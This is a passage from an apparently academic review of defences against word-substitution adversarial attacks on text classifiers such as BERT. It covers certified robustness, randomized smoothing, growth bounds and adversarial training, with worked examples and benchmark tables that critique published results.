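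Chen and colleagues conclude that both standard defences make models more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but their results support this mainly for SAFER. A2T left BERT's antonym result almost unchanged on MNLI and improved it from 44.9% to 36.3% on duplicate-question detection. SAFER's synonym list may be part of its problem. The experiment built the list from each word's nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors that can place opposites close together. Training on such pairs would teach the model to ignore the difference between antonyms.

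Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, gives the model both kinds of edit. Let $d(x, x_s)$ be the distance between the model's internal representations of a text and its synonym version, and $d(x, x_a)$ the distance to its antonym version. The triplet version adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by at least a margin $m$. On MNLI, training with this penalty cut antonym attack success to 34.3% with no loss of clean accuracy, but synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as against SAFER. Both tasks were chosen because they use pairs of sentences, and an antonym usually breaks the relationship between the two. Some antonyms still leave the correct label unchanged, so the antonym success rates include cases where the model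 was right to keep its answer.

### Why processing every text cannot raise the ceiling

Some defences rewrite, mask or randomise each text before classifying it. Let $X$ be the original text, $Y$ its label and $T(X)$ the processed text. Then

$$\max_h \Pr[h(T(X)) = Y] \;\le\; \max_g \Pr[g(X) = Y].$$

Processing a text and then classifying the result is itself a way of classifying the original text, so the best classifier of original texts is at least as accurate as any that processes the text first. This also holds when the processing is random, because random processing amounts to choosing at random among several fixed procedures, and the average of their accuracies cannot exceed the highest one.

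For example, suppose 40 reviews contain "cheap", of which 30 are negative, and 60 contain "inexpensive", of which 50 are positive. With no other evidence, the best classifier gets 80 of the 100 right. If a cleaning step changes "inexpensive" to "cheap", the classifier can no longer tell the 60 positive reviews from the 40 negative ones, and the best it can do is get 60 right. If most reviews had the same label for both words, merging the words would not have lowered the best possible accuracy.

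Processing a text can therefore lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. This partly supports Yuan and colleagues' complaint that purification damages ordinary texts. It does not show that the damage must be large, or that a real classifier, which always falls short of that maximum, must become less accurate.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, measured how much accuracy a method loses when it randomly replaces words in many copies of each input and takes a vote over the predictions. With BERT, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.4% on long film reviews (215 words on average), from 89.6% to 87.7% on short ones (20 words) and from 86.8% to 83.9% on SNLI (8 words), another sentence-pair task, where the method altered only one of the two sentences. Longer texts usually repeat the evidence for their label, so a classifier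 can still label them correctly after a few words are replaced.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate rules out any successful attack on one text, as long as the attacker uses only a stated set of edits. If $S(x)$ is the set of all permitted edited versions of a text $x$ with label $y$, the certificate is a proof that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed combination of edits changes the prediction. It cannot exceed accuracy under any attack that uses the same edits, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. Even a short text usually has too many edited versions to check them all.

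The proof does not show that the edits preserve meaning. If the synonym list pairs "recommend" with "urge", a certificate covers that replacement too. If the list contains opposites, a certificate can guarantee that the classifier keeps the same label after a word is replaced with its opposite, even when the label should change.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation calculates with ranges instead of checking each version separately. For each word, it finds the smallest box that contains the word's vector and those of all its permitted synonyms. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted edit can change the answer.

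*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives the rule for finding the lowest and highest outputs of a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The output is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the top. It is highest when these positions are reversed.

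A toy classifier receives one word as a two-number vector $(a, b)$ and outputs "positive" if $2a - b - 0.8$ is above zero. The vector for "superb" is $(0.6, 0.2)$, and the vector for its only synonym, "excellent", is $(1.0, 0.5)$. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.7, so both words are classified as "positive" and no permitted edit can change the output. But the box includes every $a$ from 0.6 to 1.0 and every $b$ from 0.2 to 0.5, and the lowest score in it is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.1$. That score occurs at $(0.6, 0.5)$, so the proof fails because of a point that is not the vector of any word.

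This slack grows as the ranges pass through more layers. Developers therefore penalise the network during training when the worst value in the range would give a wrong answer. This training tends to make the network less sensitive to its input in general. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, it lowered the clean accuracy of a convolutional network, a simple design that looks for short word patterns, from 89.7% to 81.7%. The accuracy of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, fell from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, the BiLSTM fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual versions of the method also do not scale well to large pre-trained models such as BERT.

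### Random masking with a vote

Randomised smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the label with the most votes. In RanMASK, a 2021 version by Jiehang Zeng and others, each copy has most of its words hidden. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the copies in which that word is visible.

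Take a text of 20 words, of which each copy keeps two. Any given word is visible in 2 of every 20 copies on average, so one changed word can affect at most 10% of the votes. In the worst case all of those votes move from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 20 percentage points. If the winner leads 70% to 30%, the answer cannot change. If each copy keeps 10 words, one changed word can affect 50% of the votes, enough to turn a unanimous result into a tie. For a text of $N$ words with $k$ kept and $c$ changed, the share of votes that the changes can affect is

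$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

| Words kept out of 20 | Votes affected by one change | By two changes | By three changes | Most changes that a unanimous vote is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19.5% | 28.4% | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 44.7% | 60.1% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 76.3% | 89.5% | 0 |

More masking therefore gives a stronger guarantee for a given lead, but it also hides the evidence that produces the lead. Suppose only one of a review's 20 words shows whether it is positive, and the classifier guesses each label equally often when that word is hidden. If each copy keeps two words, the correct label gets 10% of the votes from copies that show the word and 45% from guesses. It wins 55% to 45%, but that lead is too small to certify the answer. No amount of masking can certify it, nor should it, because the method doesn't assume that attackers use only synonyms,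 and an attacker could replace the word with its opposite. If three words each reveal the label on their own, the lead is 28.4 points, enough to certify the answer against one changed word.

The method works better on long texts, because if it keeps 20 words out of 200, one changed word can still affect only 10% of the votes, but the classifier has ten times as many words to read.

SAFER replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. If "superb" and "wondrous" have identical synonym sets, SAFER generates the same range of random copies whichever word the attacker leaves in a review, so the choice doesn't affect the vote. If the sets only partly overlap, the certificate has to account for the copies that differ. The classifier receives whole sentences, which preserve more evidence than masked ones, but the guarantee holds only for replacements on SAFER's own list. Text-CRS, published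 by Xinyu Zhang and others in 2024, extends smoothing to word reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonym replacement.

A classifier cannot usually process every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample. Huang and colleagues calculate how large a sample needs to be. If each random copy receives the correct label with probability $P$, and the vote should be wrong with probability below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

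$$n > \frac{-2 \ln \varepsilon}{(2P-1)^2}$$

copies. For $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $P = 2/3$, that means 208 copies. At $P = 0.9$, 36 are enough, and at $P = 0.6$ the number rises to 576. Each copy needs its own run of the classifier, so a vote over 208 copies takes about 208 times as much computation as a single answer.

This formula protects against an unlucky sample, which is a weaker guarantee than protection against an attacker. Huang and colleagues found that for 97.6% of IMDB reviews, BERT still answered correctly on more than two thirds of randomly edited copies, even though an attack succeeded 87.1% of the time. But the random copies are made from whatever text is submitted. If an attacker submits an edited review, the bound applies only if the classifier is also right on at least two thirds of the random copies of that edited review, which the formula cannot establish.

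### Bounds on how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud take a different approach, which limits how sensitive the network is to its input. Their Growth Bound Matrix has an entry $M_{ij}$ for each output $i$ and input number $j$, and the entry is an upper limit on how fast that output can change as that input changes. If a synonym shifts the input numbers by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$, output $i$ changes by at most

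$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Suppose three numbers in a word vector each shift by 0.1, and the entries for both labels' scores are 2, 1 and 0.5. Each score can then change by at most 0.35. If the correct label leads by 1.2, its lead cannot fall below 0.5, so the answer cannot change. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards outputs that change slowly as the input changes. Yang and colleagues had recommended the same property for image classifiers.

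Small entries are not a certificate until someone makes this comparison for each text. For recurrent networks, the published matrix also covers only one step, from one word vector and the network's current memory to the next output. A proof for a whole review would have to include how earlier replacements changed the memory.

The method also applies to S4, a state-space model that processes a text word by word and updates its memory with a fixed linear formula. Because the formula is linear, the limits follow directly from the model's parameters. On IMDB, an undefended S4 had 88.1% clean accuracy. With the defence, its accuracy under attack was 49.4% for PWWS, 52.6% for TextFooler and 42.6% for PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of replacements. With the same defence, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 76.8% under PWWS and 84.3% under PSO.

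Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits $T_{ijk}$ on curvature, meaning how fast the sensitivity itself changes. Their bound on the change in output $i$ is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

They describe the result as a tighter certificate, but the formula cannot provide one. The first sum is already a valid limit, because $M$ covers the fastest change anywhere in the permitted range. Adding a second term that is never negative can only loosen it. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the network's actual sensitivity at the original text, which may be much lower than the maximum. Penalising curvature during training may still make the network more robust, but that has to be shown by experiment.

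### What the published figures measure

Bouri and Saoud compare four of these methods on BERT, using IMDB reviews and the TextFooler attack. Without a defence, BERT's accuracy was 92.1% on clean reviews and 10.3% under attack.

| Method | Edits that the guarantee covers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Replacements from the defender's synonym list | 93.5% | 9.5% |
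| RanMASK | Any replacement of a limited number of words | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| Text-CRS | Synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion, within set limits | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | Replacements that shift word vectors by a known amount | 92.1% | 90.6% |

These figures are accuracies against one attack, not certified accuracies, and the attack may use edits that a guarantee does not cover. Huang and colleagues also tested SAFER with BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, and found 88.0% clean accuracy and 85.5% under attack. Their accuracy under attack is 76 points higher than Bouri and Saoud's. Huang and colleagues took candidate replacements from another dictionary and allowed at most five per word, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings. A mismatch between the attacker's synonyms and the defender's may therefore explain part of the gap. Bouri and Saoud's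 higher clean accuracy would also fit a model trained on random synonyms but used without the vote.

The loss in clean accuracy from SAFER varies just as much. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3.3 points on short film reviews, 5.7 on IMDB and 19.8 on SNLI (from 86.8% to 67.0%). Chen and colleagues, who describe only SAFER's training procedure, found almost no loss with BERT on either of their sentence-pair tasks.

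Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB for the Growth Bound Matrix, but the only measures they define are clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The figure matches the accuracy of both their convolutional network and their BiLSTM under the PSO attack. Under the PWWS attack, the same two networks scored 76.3% and 76.8%. If both attacks used only the permitted synonyms, neither network's certified accuracy could be higher than its PWWS score.

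The results are still encouraging as ordinary attack tests. On IMDB, the defended convolutional network had 90.2% clean accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the undefended one, whose accuracy fell to 1.4% under the PSO attack. The defence lowered the BiLSTM's clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers by 1.7 points. If stronger attacks give similar results, a defence patch can greatly improve robustness to synonym replacement with little or no loss of accuracy, at least in small networks.

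The S-GBT paper also presents a result under PSO as certified accuracy, reporting 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, so the 90.7% is a share of those texts. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, which makes its accuracy under attack, as usually measured over all texts, about 57.4% (0.907 × 0.633).

| Network and dataset | Growth Bound Matrix: clean | Growth Bound Matrix: under PSO | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: under PSO, share of all texts |
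|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

Bouri and colleagues report that S-GBT improves on the Growth Bound Matrix by up to 23.4 points. But if the Growth Bound Matrix scores count all sampled texts, as the description of that method implies, S-GBT is worse in all four comparisons, both on clean text and under attack.

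## Experiments on training classifiers to resist attacks

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so only attacks on the trained model can show how robust it is. Two benchmarks have compared many versions of this defence under the same conditions, so it is well suited to checking the complaints about assumed knowledge and lost accuracy.

### A minimum over a worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower its average loss $L$, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each text instead:

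$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the altered version in $S(x)$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so developers train on the worst version that a quick search finds. Harmful versions that the search misses have no effect on training, so the method can't guarantee that the classifier will resist them.

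In the two main forms, $x'$ is either an edited text or the original text with its word vectors shifted.

### Training on edited texts

Yoo and Qi's A2T adds the loss on an attacked text to the loss on the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \alpha\, L(f_\theta(A(x)), y)\bigr].$$

$A(x)$ is the text that an attack produces from $x$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the attacked text, which they set to 1. They first train for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on ordinary texts. Before each of the next three epochs, they attack training texts until the number of successful edits equals 20% of the training set, then train on the original and edited texts together.

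In the TextFooler example, the classifier assigns the original film review a probability of 0.96 for "positive", so its loss is $-\ln 0.96 = 0.04$. The version with "wondrous" and "absorbing" has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.80. A training step changes the parameters to lower the sum of the two losses, 0.84, nearly all of which comes from the edited sentence.

The attack has to be fast, because it runs again before every adversarial epoch. A2T ranks words by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss changes with small changes to each word's vector. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word, whereas TextFooler runs the model once per word. A2T also uses a smaller model to check sentence similarity. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, A2T's attack took 5,988 seconds, while TextFooler's took 17,268.

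A2T chooses replacements for a word from its nearest neighbours in the same adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses. A variant, A2T-MLM, instead uses words that BERT predicts would fit the sentence.

### Shifting word vectors

The second form never edits the text. If $X$ holds the vectors of all the words in a text and $\delta$ is a shift of those vectors, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\Bigr],$$

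where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the shift. The usual way to search for a bad shift is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers first used on images. It repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift and $\alpha$ is now the length of a step. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks the shift back to size $\varepsilon$ if it has grown too large.

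The toy classifier from the interval example labels a word "positive" when $2a - b - 0.8$ is above zero. "Superb", at $(0.6, 0.2)$, scores 0.2. The loss rises fastest if $a$ falls twice as much as $b$ rises. A step of length 0.1 in that direction leads to $(0.511, 0.245)$, which scores $-0.02$, so the label changes to "negative". No word has that vector, and the step needs no list of synonyms. Training then corrects the classifier at the shifted point. With a standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, one update changes the formula to roughly $2.26a - 0.88b - 0.29$, which raises the shifted point's score to 0.64.

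FreeLB and TAVAT are variants of this scheme, and InfoBERT adds two penalties from information theory. Their developers mostly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data and kept the shifts small. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed the size limit from FreeLB and called the result FreeLB++. The limit had kept every shift within the same small distance, however many steps the search took. Without it, $t$ steps can move the vectors by up to $t\alpha$, so more steps widen the search.

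### What the defender has to know

Whether a method trains on texts or on vectors does not settle what it assumes. ASCC and DNE both work with vectors, but keep them inside the region spanned by a word and its synonyms. If the vectors of "superb" and its synonyms are $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the permitted points are the weighted averages

$$\sum_{j} c_j v_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1.$$

This is a tighter region than the box in interval bound propagation, but it still depends on the list.

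The synonym encoding method, or SEM, depends on the list even more directly. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, put a lookup table in front of the classifier that gives each group of synonyms one code. A word's synonyms are its ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5. They build the table by going through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest. A word without a code takes the code of its closest coded synonym, or becomes its own code if no synonym has one. Its remaining uncoded synonyms then get the same code. The classifier is trained as usual, but on coded texts. If "superb" and "wondrous" share a code, swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's input, but the table gives no protection against a replacement from outside the group.

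| Method | What it does | Needs a synonym set |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, A2T | Adds the outputs of an attack to the training data | Yes, and a working attack |
| SEM | Gives each group of synonyms one code | Yes |
| ASCC, DNE | Shifts vectors within the region spanned by synonyms | Yes |
| SAFER | Replaces words with random synonyms | Yes |
| PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT, InfoBERT | Shifts vectors in any harmful direction | No |
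| Flooding-X | Keeps the training loss from falling towards zero | No |

Yuan and colleagues' criticism that training needs adversarial examples in advance is therefore only partly true of the methods in the top half of the table, which need only a guess at the attacker's replacements. It doesn't apply to the methods in the last two rows. PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT are especially relevant because Yuan and colleagues used them as baselines for their own model.

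### When the attacker uses other synonyms

Li and colleagues measured the effect of guessing the attacker's synonyms wrongly. They trained BERT on AG News with three synonym-based defences, first using the attacker's own synonym set and then a different one built from ordinary GloVe vectors. About 70% of the words in the GloVe set also appeared in the attacker's set, and for those words the attacker's set included 73% of the GloVe set's synonyms.

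| Defence | TextFooler: same set | TextFooler: different set | TextBugger: same set | TextBugger: different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

When the defences used a different set of synonyms from the attacker's, they kept between a quarter and two thirds of the improvement they had with the attacker's set. Results obtained with shared synonyms therefore overstate what a defender would get in practice. But some of the loss may come from the quality of the synonyms rather than the mismatch, because the different set came from ordinary GloVe vectors, which give worse synonyms than the attacker's adjusted vectors.

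Wang and colleagues' results for SEM need the same caution. With SEM, BERT's accuracy on AG News under the PWWS attack rose from 68.0% to 88.5%. However, they built the synonym sets for all the methods they compared from the same adjusted vectors. If the attacks also used those vectors, the test conditions favoured SEM.

### Fast training without synonyms

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tried to get strong results without any synonym list. Their method, FAT, shifts word vectors as PGD does but takes only one step. They had compared one-step shifts with many-step shifts on 1,000 IMDB texts and found that the two pointed the same way, up or down, in more than 90% of the vector's dimensions for most of training. Shifts for the same text in successive epochs also agreed, in 77% to 97% of dimensions. FAT therefore starts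 each search in the direction that the previous epoch found:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{U(0,\varepsilon_0) \odot \operatorname{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_{\delta_0} L}{\|\nabla_{\delta_0} L\|_2}.$$

Here $\delta'$ is the text's shift from the previous epoch, $U(0,\varepsilon_0)$ is a small random size for each dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. The text has $n$ words, each represented by $d$ numbers.

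FAT takes less time per epoch than PGD because it needs fewer backward passes through the network, which take up most of the training time. PGD with five steps needs six passes per text per epoch, five to find the shift and one to update the model, while FAT needs two. Ten epochs of PGD and 30 epochs of FAT therefore both use 60 passes per text.

Yang and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB, AG News, QNLI (a sentence-pair task) and DBpedia (14 topics), attacking 800 texts from each. The table gives accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning first and with FAT second.

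| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.0% → 95.0% | 24.5% → 70.8% | 20.3% → 55.1% | 48.7% → 75.0% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 95.1% | 20.5% → 62.3% | 6.5% → 48.0% | 42.7% → 63.6% |
| QNLI | 90.6% → 91.1% | 5.3% → 48.3% | 3.5% → 33.0% | 10.9% → 44.3% |
| DBpedia | 99.3% → 99.4% | 19.0% → 92.0% | 28.4% → 81.3% | 53.3% → 92.9% |

These gains are large, and the method achieves them without lowering clean accuracy or using the attacker's synonyms. Most of them seem to come from longer training. After ten epochs, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was 37.8% on IMDB, 37.1% on AG News and 29.1% on QNLI, compared with 26.3%, 37.2% and 28.1% for PGD. When Yang and colleagues also ran PGD for 30 epochs, it came close to FAT on IMDB but took about three times as long as the version of FAT with random starting shifts. They report no result for ordinary fine-tuning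 over 30 epochs, so it is unclear how much of the gain would come from longer training alone. They also took the fine-tuning figures for the first three datasets from the Flooding-X paper.

FAT also outperformed ASCC, a synonym-based method, in a direct comparison. After about ten hours of training RoBERTa on IMDB, FAT reached 74.4% accuracy under TextFooler attacks and ASCC reached 51.9%. After five hours, the figures were 30.9% and 2.3%.

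### Changes in clean accuracy

The next table shows how much each method changed BERT's clean accuracy in Li and colleagues' benchmark, in percentage points, alongside the accuracy under TextFooler. If defences reduce clean accuracy, the changes should be negative. Undefended BERT scored 94.5% on clean AG News texts and 92.1% on clean IMDB reviews. Methods that need synonyms used the mismatched set.

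| Method | AG News: clean | IMDB: clean | AG News: under TextFooler | IMDB: under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Augmentation | −0.1 | −0.2 | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| MixADA | −0.2 | −0.2 | 37.5% | 19.0% |
| DNE | −0.6 | −1.7 | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | −2.2 | −4.3 | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | −0.2 | −0.6 | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| PGD | +0.2 | +1.1 | 24.8% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +0.9 | 31.6% | 29.4% |
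| TAVAT | +0.3 | +0.9 | 31.0% | 28.2% |
| InfoBERT | +0.6 | −0.1 | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| FreeLB++ | +0.6 | +1.1 | 51.5% | 45.3% |

MixADA is a form of augmentation that also trains on blends of examples. All five methods that rely on synonyms or attack outputs lost some clean accuracy on both datasets, though only ASCC and DNE lost more than a point. The five methods that shift vectors freely improved clean accuracy in nine of ten cases. FreeLB++ was the most robust method in the table and had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, tied with InfoBERT on one and PGD on the other.

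Bouri and Saoud report 9.5% accuracy for SAFER under TextFooler on IMDB, while Li and colleagues report 39.5%. Both papers give the same figures for undefended BERT, 92.1% without an attack and 10.3% under TextFooler, so Bouri and Saoud may have copied the comparison from Li and colleagues' benchmark and dropped the 3 from 39.5%.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, later benchmarked methods that need no synonyms. They used two sets of short film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and two sentence-pair tasks (MRPC and SciTail), and attacked every text in each test set. The methods include label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below full certainty, and temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by 10 during training.

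| Method, with BERT | SST-2: clean | MR: clean | MRPC: clean | SciTail: clean | MR: under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 85.55% | 84.40% | 92.80% | 3.9% |
| PGD | +1.10 | +0.38 | −0.34 | +0.29 | 12.9% |
| FreeLB | +0.44 | +0.75 | +1.05 | +0.80 | 6.7% |
| TAVAT | +1.10 | +0.47 | −0.11 | −0.51 | 8.3% |
| Flooding-X | −1.70 | 0.00 | −1.73 | −1.22 | 5.4% |
| Label smoothing | +0.22 | +1.04 | +0.12 | −0.47 | 13.6% |
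| Temperature scaling | +0.17 | +0.47 | −0.63 | −0.47 | 35.3% |

Many of these changes are too small to mean much. MR has 1,066 test reviews, so PGD's gain of 0.38 points amounts to four more reviews classified correctly. IMDB has 25,000, and a gain of 1.1 points there is well outside the error from sampling test texts, although another training run might give a different figure. The losses are also small, and no method in Wang and Lin's main comparison lost more than 1.73 points on any of the four tasks, even with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, included.

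In Wang and Lin's results, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT failed to make BERT robust, leaving its accuracy below 13% under TextFooler on MR. Wang and Lin used each attack's default settings, whereas Li and colleagues capped the number of queries and the share of words an attack could change, at 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. Short reviews are also harder to defend because they contain few redundant clues to the label. Temperature scaling did much better, but distorted confidence can also produce such gains by obstructing the attack's search.

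Results for Flooding-X have varied depending on who ran the test. Yang and colleagues cite figures from its original paper of 97.5% clean accuracy on IMDB, 2.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and 40.5% accuracy under TextFooler. When they ran it themselves with RoBERTa, it was still fairly robust, at 44.8%, but its clean accuracy only matched ordinary fine-tuning. In Wang and Lin's tests, it barely helped and often reduced accuracy.

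SEM reduces accuracy more consistently. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.8 points in all twelve combinations of three datasets and four kinds of network. Unlike free vector training, SEM merges words before classification, which can lower the highest accuracy a classifier can reach.

### Why training can raise accuracy, and when it stops

A network with a hundred million parameters can fit its training texts closely, including accidental details of the exact word vectors. If training shifts each text's vectors differently, those details become unreliable, and the model has to rely on evidence that survives the shift. Edited texts can have a similar effect. A rare word such as "wondrous" may hardly appear in the original training set, and each edited review that contains it adds a labelled example.

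The added examples help only if their labels are right. Yoo and Qi's two sources of replacements show this well:

| Change in BERT's clean accuracy | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, adjusted word vectors | +0.52 | +0.21 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| A2T-MLM, BERT's predictions | −0.92 | −1.60 | −0.49 | −2.42 |

BERT's predictions, like BAE's replacements, often change the meaning, so the model trains on examples whose old labels are now wrong. The pattern was the same with RoBERTa, where the predicted words lowered accuracy on SNLI by 3.00 points. The loss of accuracy here therefore comes much more from bad synonyms than from robustness itself.

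Vector shifts that are too large can cause the same problem. In Li and colleagues' tests of FreeLB++, clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack at 30. Between those points, extra steps improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and beyond 30 steps both declined. The finished model was still more accurate on clean text than undefended BERT. FAT's clean accuracy stayed almost constant while the step size $\varepsilon$ was between 0.1 and 0.4, but larger steps lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, most of all on QNLI.

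Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, examined how a very large shift changes a sentence. They ran FreeLB++ for about 30 long steps on a news item about Tiger Woods, then replaced each shifted vector with the nearest real word. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". A model trained on those shifted vectors learns to label a jumble of words "sports", which can't help it classify a real article.

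### Attacks that the training did not include

Yoo and Qi tested whether their A2T models also resisted attacks not used in training. They tried four, two of which take replacement words from dictionaries that A2T never used. With BERT on IMDB, the success rate fell for all four: from 85.0% to 66.0% for TextFooler, 60.5% to 46.7% for BAE, 87.5% to 70.9% for PWWS and 43.8% to 16.5% for PSO. On the short reviews in MR, A2T barely helped against the first three. TextFooler's success rate, for example, fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

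The IMDB model looks far more robust on a fixed set of adversarial examples than under direct attack. It correctly classified 94.0% of the reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool ordinary BERT, but TextFooler's attacks on the model itself succeeded 66.0% of the time.

SemRoDe transfers better on short texts. Formento and colleagues use the outputs of one attack, but instead of only teaching the model their labels, they add a penalty for any difference between its internal representations of original texts and of attacked ones:

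$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, D(H_{\text{original}}, H_{\text{attacked}}).$$

$H$ is a batch of representations, $D$ measures how far apart two batches are, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. BERT was trained on MR with each of four attacks in turn, and each resulting model was tested against all four.

| Training | PWWS | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
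| Augmentation with TextFooler | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| A2T | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

The choice of attack used to generate SemRoDe's training texts made little difference, although the attacks take their replacement words from different sources. This weakens the objection that defences assume knowledge of the attack, even for methods that train on attack outputs, because the defender seems to need examples from some word-replacement attack but not necessarily the one an attacker will use. Clean accuracy was 86.0% before the training and 85.8% to 86.0% after. However, these are one group's results on its own method, and even the best SemRoDe model classified fewer than half of the short reviews correctly under attack.

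Free vector training has no particular attack to overfit to, but its protection is uneven too. On AG News, FreeLB++ scored 51.5% under TextFooler but only 41.8% under BERT-ATTACK, where plain FreeLB did slightly better. FAT held up fairly well against GBDA, a white-box attack, with 46.8% accuracy on IMDB compared with 0.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Against MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, its accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 9.3% for Flooding-X. Yang and colleagues call this an essential defence, but it is a weak one, since the classifier still fails on more than 90% of attacked texts.

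### The cost of training

Wang and Lin timed the training of RoBERTa on three datasets, and Formento and colleagues timed seven epochs of training BERT on MR. The table gives each training time, including the time spent generating attacked texts, as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Method | Wang and Lin | Formento and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding-X | 1.1–1.3 | – |
| Label smoothing, temperature scaling | 1.0–1.2 | – |
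| Augmentation with TextFooler | – | 2.4 |
| FreeLB | 2.2–3.1 | – |
| TAVAT | 2.6–4.2 | – |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler | – | 3.4 |
| PGD | 4.1–10.2 | – |
| A2T | – | 9.1 |
| FreeLB++ | – | 12.7 |
| InfoBERT | – | 14.8 |

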